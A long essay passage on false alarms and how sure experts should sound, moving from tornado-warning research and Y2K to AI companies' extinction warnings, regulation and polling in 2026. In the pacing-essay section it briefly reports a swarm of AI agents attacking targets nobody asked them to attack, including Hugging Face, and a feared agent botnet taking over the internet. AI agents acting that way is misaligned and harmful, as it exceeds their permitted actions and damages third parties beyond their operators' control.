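The most worrying evidence comes from casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's memories of what they did. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and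 areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason.

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the tornado warning system made more errors had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings. People with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust, so a forecaster who warns less often to protect trust could lose it anyway.

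Lim and colleagues found no such damage. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states and compared the answers with each county's warning record. In the average respondent's county, nearly 90% of warnings had been false alarms, but respondents put the figure at 39%. The real and perceived rates were practically uncorrelated. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had acted on a past warning, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies.

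The published statistics allow for only a small effect. At the usual 95% confidence, the odds that people took action in a county with a false-alarm ratio one standard deviation above average could have been up to about 4% lower in one pair of surveys, or 8% lower in the other. Even if everybody who died in a tornado had ignored the warning, this reduction would account for at most roughly 9% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter found at least 12%, so the two studies do conflict.

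Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react to a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44% would be more critical of it and 38% would second-guess it. Some people evidently expected to be both more responsive and more critical. Respondents said that when a tornado did not arrive, they mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than they had felt during the warning.

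### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that people don't count false alarms the way forecasters do. Officially, a warning is a false alarm if the tornado strikes outside the place or time in the warning. But a resident who hears that the tornado hit the next town will probably think the warning was justified. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 Americans in which definitions of a false alarm varied widely, and some people thought it meant a siren going off by accident.

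That earlier survey also found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, even though they didn't think false alarms were more common. False alarms may change people's habits without changing their opinions, or those counties may differ in some other way, which is a possible problem for every study that compares places.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys of people's perceptions. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were *more* common were more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten percentage points in the perceived false alarm rate. This is probably because people who took shelter remember the times when nothing came, rather than because false alarms encourage people to take shelter. Existing distrust could also explain part of the link that Ripberger and colleagues found, if people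 who already distrust the weather service notice more of its errors.

The reason for a false alarm probably matters too. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a University College London briefing note, advises that a single false alarm usually won't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. But warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an extreme case in Carnation, a Washington state town below a dam. After repeated false alarms, the mayor still drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded, but found that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. People have good reason to stop relying on equipment that malfunctions, but they would have much less reason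 to stop relying on a forecaster who honestly gave a 10% chance of disaster several times and no disaster followed.

### False alarms in the laboratory

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense above a 20% chance of frost. A computer advised some players to salt whenever the chance reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Half the players who got advice also saw the probability of frost. Everyone played 60 nights, 18 of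 them freezing.

| Adviser's threshold | Warnings | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust, on a scale from 1 to 6, tended to rise as false alarms became rarer. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, how closely players followed the advice, or how well they decided. With the threshold at 20%, giving players the probability along with the advice clearly improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice, but the gain in trust fell just short of significance. Players who got only the advice cost the town about $130 a night more than perfect play would have. Adding the probability saved about $59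 of that, while raising the threshold saved about $16.

The experiment probably understates the effect false alarms can have, because more than half of the warnings were false alarms in every version. It can't show what would happen if that share fell from 90% to 10%.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a stronger cry-wolf effect in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The loss occurred half the time on average, so players without a forecast usually did better to take the risk. When the chance of a loss was high enough to make paying worthwhile, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw only a recommendation to pay. The more false alarms players had seen, the less likely they were to follow advice to depart from their usual choice, and this effect was at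 least 50% larger when the advice came without a probability. Bolton and Katok blame the false certainty of a flat recommendation. Explaining how the recommendation had been calculated helped little.

PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people in tests trusted a tornado warning more, and better understood how likely a tornado was, when the warning included a probability.

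Stating a probability may discourage precautions when the probability is small, as it often is for AI risks. In an earlier version of the salting game, LeClerc found that when the chance of frost was about 17 to 23%, just enough to justify salting, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who saw only a temperature forecast. A researcher who replaces "serious risk" with "a 3% chance" may keep more credibility when nothing happens, but may also persuade fewer people to take worthwhile precautions.

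### Y2K and the warning that may have worked

A disaster may also not happen because people heeded the warning. In the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers had worked on the problem for over a decade before most of the public heard of it. Governments spent billions on repairs, an international centre tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia cooperated to stop date errors in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the whole thing had been a panic.

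The quiet New Year was weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose one expert had put the chance of major disruption without repairs at 50%, another had put it at 2%, and both expected the repairs to remove 95% of the risk. The first expert would then have given a quiet New Year a 97.5% chance, and the second 99.9%. A listener who had thought them equally likely to be right should have ended up about 49% confident in the first.

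Engineers could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system. If the system failed, the fault was real and the repair was needed, but the test didn't show whether the result would have been a blackout or an invoice with the wrong date.

Critics of the spending point to countries and small businesses that did much less and also had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because those who did little often used software that others had already repaired. Many also depended less on computers and could wait to fix things until they broke. A fair verdict is that the fault was real and the important systems needed repairing, but the most frightening predictions were probably exaggerated, though nobody can now say by how much.

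AI companies that credit their safeguards for a year without a catastrophe face the same difficulty. The closest equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to check for Y2K failures would be testing the same model with its safeguards removed. Y2K also had a known remedy, which made governments fairly confident before the date arrived. Researchers have no agreed remedy for the loss of control over advanced AI, so a year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence that anyone has fixed the problem.

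### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

One defender of AI safety responded by looking for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. None of the prominent accusations contained one, and a public appeal on Twitter produced none that met the standard. The search was informal, and the appeal reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. The search did turn up some demands for regulation that now look far too strict. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, treated AI models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations as a possible threat to human existence. Meta had already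 released a model trained with more than that for anyone to download.

Under the cost-loss rule, asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. But listeners decide for themselves what counts as a false alarm, as the tornado surveys found. Someone who remembers scientists calling for a pause in 2023, and has seen no disaster since, may well count that call as a false alarm, even though no scientist thinks they gave one.

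But the same surveys are also a problem for the critics. Residents of the American south-east had lived through far more false alarms than they realised, so the public may not keep a careful count of failed warnings about AI either. Roose's claim is about what the public believes, so a list of old predictions can't settle it. Researchers would need to ask the same people over several years which warnings they remember, whether they think those warnings failed, and how much they trust the people who gave them.

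Counting false alarms also depends on whether each warning is a separate forecast. A tornado warning expires within hours, and the next one is a new forecast. A researcher who says every year that AI may cause extinction by 2100 is repeating one forecast, whose deadline hasn't passed. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, found them still committed to their cause after a series of setbacks. That is reasonable if they expected the danger to arrive later, but would be harder to justify if they had predicted a catastrophe by then.

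Marcus makes almost the opposite complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that warnings of imminent AGI made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, and that the government eventually started to believe the warnings. If he is right, the harm came from people believing the warnings too much, and research on false alarms has little bearing on it.

### The fear of a backlash in 2028

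Some people who take the risk seriously have worried about their own credibility. In 2023, after many leading scientists and politicians had endorsed warnings about extinction, one member of the AI risk community cautioned that this support might have come too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, people in 2028 might look back on the alarm of 2023 as silly, just as the danger was becoming acute. They advised others to say openly that dangerous AI could well take over a decade to arrive, but that the work had to start anyway because nobody could rule out it coming sooner.

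Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh. So far they seem closer to the truth, since AI has progressed faster than most forecasting panels expected. Many people may see the years since 2023 as a time when a real danger missed them, rather than a time when there was no danger. The counterargument was that people who use AI every day without coming to harm will decide it is safe, which is also possible. The hazard studies can't settle this, but the laboratory results support the original advice, because a warning that includes its uncertainty loses less credibility when nothing happens.

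### How many false alarms are worth it?

Another response to the charge is that a good lookout should raise many false alarms. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as the measures needed to avert it, people should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real one. On this view, mocking every warning that doesn't come true is dangerous because it teaches people who see a real risk to keep quiet until they are certain.

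The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that listeners keep responding. A shepherd with a ratio of 100 to 1 may have neighbours with a ratio of 10 to 1, who would be better off staying at home long before the ninety-ninth alarm. A false alarm can also waste much more than an hour's run up a hill. Publishing a test result 99 times for nothing is cheap, while halting the training of large models 99 times for nothing would be very expensive, so the same low probability might justify publishing but not halting.

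Listeners also need a way to tell people who warn with good reason from those who warn too readily. Defenders of frequent warnings sensibly suggest scoring people on a long record of predictions, but for risks of about 1%, that record would need some 300 warnings (see the earlier arithmetic on calibration). In practice, listeners will have to judge people who warn about AI mostly by their forecasts of nearer and more likely events.

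### The title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a warning that people will associate with a year. In the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025), who has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the title *AI 2027* would draw attention in the short term but damage credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. With hindsight, he thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

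The experiments give some support to the objection. The authors said inside the scenario that 2027 was one possibility among many, but the title gives no probability, and false alarms hurt flat statements most in Bolton and Katok's game. But Mackie's advice suggests that one false alarm does little harm if people understand it, and the authors have been explaining changes to their forecasts since long before the deadline. Another participant in the discussion thought nobody would hold the title against them as long as AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027. Such a near miss is quite likely under the authors' latest forecasts.

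Avoiding dates may not have protected Yudkowsky either. He maintained that he had only ever said he didn't know when dangerous AI would arrive. A critic replied that he had implied early dates through a public bet about 2030 and a remark about whether today's children would live to see kindergarten. If listeners will infer a date anyway, a speaker does better to state one, with a probability and a range, than to let them guess from a title or a joke.

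## Why are AI companies' warnings doubted, whatever confidence they state?

Critics doubt AI companies' warnings mainly because the companies have a stake in what people believe, whatever probability they state. A high estimate of danger may advertise a powerful product, a low one may protect sales, and a call for regulation may burden rivals. Many people also hear a warning only after a headline has changed its date, number or speaker, as happened to the most widely read warning of September 2026.

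### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all ...", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit to fear in private. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

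*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that two of Anthropic's team leaders backed Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, agreed with him and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

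| Speaker | Whose belief | Probability | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | None ("could") | AI kills everyone | The end of the decade |
| Hubinger | His own | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade, so about September 2036 |
| Marks | "AI developers" | None ("could") | Extinction or something similarly bad | "The next few years" |

Only Hubinger gave a probability, and "more than 10%" is a lower bound. Both 11% and 90% would fit it, so it can't be graded with a Brier score. He also said the risk from existing models was low, and that he was worried about future ones that might improve themselves. GDN Online pointed out that he didn't explain how AI would wipe people out. Still, he did much of what the research on communicating uncertainty recommends. He gave a number and a time span, made clear whose estimate it was, and admitted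 what his company didn't know, but his post lacked evidence.

### What the coverage changed

Some reports merged the posts. Axios opened by saying that the three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's date but not Hubinger's. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, who had given no probability, and added a deadline that Hubinger had not set. The article itself attributed both correctly. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline would have more than doubled the near-term risk.

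Other reports changed the conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’ Within 10 Years*, left "more than" out of the headline. The opening sentence replaced the ten years with "in the future" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. A reader could conclude that the 10% applies only if companies neglect safety, though Maxwell printed the whole post further down. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quoted Hubinger accurately, but then said that Anthropic had no plan and wasn't on a path to finding one. Hubinger had said only that it did "not yet" have a plan and was "not clearly" on a path to one.

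News coverage and commentary also misreported who was giving the warnings. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, though he still worked at Anthropic. NDTV said Coxon had left Anthropic after three years, when he had been there for four months. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented one employee's estimate as a threat by the company. PBS weakened Coxon's claim, reporting that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life.

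Summarizing the estimate accurately didn't take much more space. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* included "more than 10%", the ten-year timeframe, the low risk from existing models and the concern about future ones within its first few paragraphs. A handful of articles is too few to show how common each mistake was. But if humanity survives to 2031, some people will probably count Hubinger's estimate as a failed prediction about 2030.

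### Sincere, and possibly also advertising

Even an accurately reported warning is hard to interpret if the speaker might have given it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company's leaders privately fear a catastrophe and that they don't. Leaders who were afraid would issue a warning 80% of the time, and leaders who weren't would issue one 60% of the time for the publicity. Hearing a warning should then raise the listener's confidence that the leaders are afraid from 50% to only 57%. If unworried leaders would warn just 10% of the time, it should rise to 89%. (All these figures are invented.)

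A stated probability helps listeners judge whether an AI company's leaders are worried only if worried and unworried leaders would choose different figures. Either kind of leader can write "25%" as easily as "5%", so a listener who suspects a sales pitch can suspect it at either figure.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the fullest case that the warnings are a sales pitch. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. Customers may conclude that AI capable of this can surely handle everyday tasks such as answering their emails. Serazio notes that prominent figures in technology gave similar warnings in March 2023, when they called for a pause in training more powerful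 models, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed.

Serazio argues, without accusing anyone of lying, that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it as advertising. Proving the speaker sincere therefore wouldn't answer his criticism. But he offers no evidence that the warnings have increased sales or investment. They could also frighten customers away and encourage governments to restrict the product, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. His argument is more plausible for investors, who might see an alarming product as valuable, than for the product's intended users.

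*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points to Anthropic's financial incentives. When the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

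There is good evidence that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere. Against the theory that the warnings are publicity, Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that AI researchers have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, when Anthropic didn't exist and so had no share price to raise. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up money and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He did still own shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to raise their price.

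Someone could accept that AI developers sincerely hold the beliefs Coxon reported and still think the developers are wrong. Their agreement may also partly reflect who chooses to work in AI safety. But staff at these companies see models that the public hasn't seen, and Axios argues that this makes it reckless to ignore them. It concedes in the same article that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

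Another common objection is that anyone who really believed this would stop building AI. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why they might not. If Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance of things going well if they build advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if someone else does, then dropping out would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. So continuing to build AI doesn't prove that they are insincere. But every company can make the same calculation by assuming that it is the safest, and at most one of them can be right. Coxon said that colleagues' fears of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive, and that those fears can help justify pushing ahead.

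### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies turn the rules to their own advantage. Accusations of it intensified as Amodei's requests became more specific.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve AI models, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation had led to accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Agreement between rivals makes it less likely that one of them invented the danger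 to hurt the others, but it doesn't rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because all four might benefit from rules that keep small companies out.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their most advanced models
- government agencies or licensed outsiders would test those models
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee
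- companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones
- the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called this obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $40 million.

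Sacks had made related objections throughout the autumn. In September he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted the threat of lawsuits over faulty products to keep them careful, rather than official approval. In October, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that he had complained about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Sacks thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

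The strength of the fixed-cost argument depends on which companies the law would cover. If the law applies above a fixed computing threshold, it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but lawmakers could raise the threshold over time. Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about smaller models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and modify.

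Some of Amodei's requests don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability, in passages that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. But a rule that slows everyone equally suits whoever is ahead, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, Anthropic's own statement that one company pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is".

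People who want strict regulation can share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge of capture is about who benefits from a rule, not whether the danger is real. A law could protect people from a real danger and also protect large companies from competition. Although outsiders can't know what an executive is thinking, they can examine this charge directly by reading a bill and working out who would pay for it.

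### How much did the delay cost?

Actions can be better evidence of sincerity than words if they require sacrifices that an unworried company wouldn't make. Part 2 of Amodei's essay announced several actions. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research on improving later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

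Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, and thinks the essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. The figures are medians from the organisation's model and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
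|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later (probably a slight underestimate) |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI speeds up its own development | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, if it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later |

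The six-week delay has such a small effect largely because Anthropic's other research continued. But these figures measure how much the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI, not what it costs Anthropic. A company could lose a lot of revenue by releasing a model six weeks late and still hardly slow the field. Outsiders would need to know the cost to the company to judge its sincerity, but they don't know it.

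Outsiders don't know whether the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, and that faking one would waste the company's credibility for very little gain. These replies are reasonable, but they rest on guesses about what people inside the company would do.

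If worried leaders would delay training 40% of the time and unworried ones 10% of the time, news of a delay should raise a listener's confidence that the leaders are worried from 50% to 80%. If a delay hurts the company so little that unworried leaders would do it 30% of the time, confidence should rise only to 57%, no more than in the earlier example of a warning that might have been publicity.

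The timing can also be interpreted in more than one way. Part 2 appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the delay doesn't rebut Karpf's complaint that the company didn't postpone the sale. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, says the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't.

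### What polls measure

Polls in 2026 found widespread distrust of AI companies, though their questions differed. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five British people weren't fans of the big AI companies. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 21 October that most US voters don't trust AI executives to act for the good of society. In November, YouGov asked Americans a more general question, how trustworthy they rate the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026).

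Someone can dislike a company and still believe its warnings. Two voters might both say they don't trust Amodei to decide for society, even if one believes his warnings, which seem to go against his interests, and the other sees them as part of the pursuit of profit. YouGov's question combines competence, honesty and good will in one rating, so it can't distinguish between these voters either.

Concern about AI and distrust of the people who make it appear together. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys in Europe and the United States that found the public was more wary of AI than impressed by it, and also distrusted technology executives. The article appeared on 20 August, almost three weeks before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have started the distrust.

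None of these polls shows what caused it. Warnings may have made people distrust the companies, or people who already distrusted technology companies may have been readier to worry about AI. Job losses, or a general dislike of very rich executives, could have contributed to both the distrust and the worry. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by showing people the same warning attributed to an AI company, a university or a government, then asking whether they believed it and whether they trusted the speaker. To measure the effect of Hubinger's post, pollsters would have needed to ask the same people the same questions before and after it.

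### What outsiders could check

Nobody can directly check a 10% chance of extinction, but an outside organisation could test Coxon and Marks's claims about what AI developers believe. It could anonymously survey staff at each company, asking for a probability, a date and a definition of the outcome, and compare the answers by seniority. The same survey would test Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public.

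In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he described a capability, testers could look for it in a secure environment without waiting for an attack. But he gave no probability and didn't say which test result would show he was wrong.

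Evaluators inside a company could check more. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see whether pretraining stopped in November, what the company used its computers for instead and how many researchers moved to safety work. That would answer much of the question about a fake delay. They could also check whether alarming or reassuring statements matched the company's test results.

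Outsiders' access to models is still uneven. Maxwell cites a CBS report that Anthropic hadn't shared its latest model with security organisations outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. Companies also publish some of their evidence. In its August safety report, Anthropic rated as low the risk that AI would cause catastrophic harm by doing research autonomously, but said it was less confident of this than before. An outsider with access to the underlying tests could judge whether the rating was fair.

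Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who depends on the company's permission may lose access after a critical report, so readers of a favourable one will wonder whether the evaluator was protecting that access. The proposed law would make access compulsory, but by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

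## How sure should leaders sound when they speak about AI risk?

Leaders should sound as sure of a danger as they are, but they can often be much firmer about what to do. A 10% chance of disaster may justify immediate precautions, so leaders who want action rarely need to claim that disaster is certain. But some campaigners think hedged warnings fail in politics, and at least one philosopher denies that scientists have a basic duty to be open about their doubts.

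### The case for sounding surer

Campaigners who favour firmer language argue that a message full of caveats can't produce urgent political action, because politicians and voters are used to plainer speech. They say that a speaker who sounds too sure loses credibility mainly with technical experts, while the people who now need persuading are the public and regulators. With so much at stake and perhaps little time left, they think a short public statement can leave out the doubts, and anyone who wants the nuances can read a longer document.

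The campaigners are right that hesitancy can backfire. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who wants experts to state their uncertainty, concedes in Issues in Science and Technology that expert knowledge can do more harm than good if it is expressed so hesitantly that overstated claims displace it. But the campaigners are probably wrong about who stops listening. In the vaccine experiment described earlier, ordinary members of the British public lost more trust in an official who had sounded too certain. People do tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but they did not think less of advisers who gave a numerical probability, so a campaigner can say "one chance in ten" and still sound confident.

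A related worry is that lay audiences misread caveats, though the evidence is mixed. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites research in which giving a range for a health risk reduced patients' understanding and made whoever gave the information less credible, but it describes the overall findings as somewhat conflicting. Experts often act on the worry anyway. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists express many views about trade agreements in seminars but drop the caveats in public, so as not to "provide ammunition to the barbarians".

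### Stephen John's argument against a duty of openness

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, using climate science as his main example. Figdor explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) that John begins with how people learn from experts they can't check. These people assume that scientific institutions work well enough for published claims to meet scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Neither assumption is about what a particular scientist privately thinks.

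Sincerity therefore matters less than it seems to. A spokesperson for a scientific panel can properly announce the panel's consensus while personally disagreeing with it. A scientist would be wrong to announce a private belief based on evidence that nobody has reviewed.

John thinks openness about how scientists work can lead people to reject sound conclusions, because many people have a mistaken idea of how science is done. They may, for example, expect certainty and take any revision as a sign of bad science. In 2009, leaked emails between climate scientists caused a scandal known as Climategate. The emails looked damaging to outsiders, though Moore says closer inspection showed nothing like fraud.

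John argues that admitting uncertainty may paralyse governments, while a forecast more precise than the evidence allows could leave people with truer beliefs overall. He calls giving such a forecast "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. He accepts that honesty should be the default, but would let scientists depart from it when the strict truth would leave people worse informed.

This gives AI campaigners less support than they might hope, because John still firmly rules out "wishful speaking" by scientists. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, quotes his definition of the term as "communicating ill-established claims for non-epistemic ends", which means asserting something the evidence doesn't support in order to achieve some other goal. John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, treats this as a form of deceit and illustrates it with pharmaceutical research.

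Climate scientists who leave out the uncertainty are simplifying a well-established conclusion. There is no equivalent conclusion about extinction from AI. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A researcher who privately thinks the chance is 10% but tells a parliament that extinction is certain, in order to get a law passed, is speaking wishfully by John's definition. John's argument might excuse leaving minor caveats out of a well-documented claim, such as that criminals use AI for fraud.

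### Why well-leading would probably fail for AI

Moore points out that well-leading stops working if the speaker admits to it. It also depends on an audience that already trusts the speaker, and is likely to do harm where people are suspicious. The 2026 polls found that AI companies face a suspicious audience. Their employees also speak publicly, as Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Campaigners have the same problem, since some have used online discussions that their opponents can read to argue for more confident messages.

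Figdor adds that scientific institutions compete for belief with companies, broadcasters and pressure groups, and can no longer assume that people will put scientists first. She argues that honesty and openness matter most for institutions without that automatic priority. People who warn about AI compete with equally fluent speakers who say the opposite, so if they are caught exaggerating, listeners have an easy reason to prefer the other side.

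Barimah draws the opposite lesson from Climategate. Because the scientists had not been open about their work, they had to explain it under suspicion after their critics leaked it. Barimah also argues that experts who address the public invite its trust, and so have a moral obligation to the people who trust them. He allows some secrets, such as how to build an atomic bomb. An AI company could keep quiet about how its model helps someone make a weapon and still say how likely it thinks such help is.

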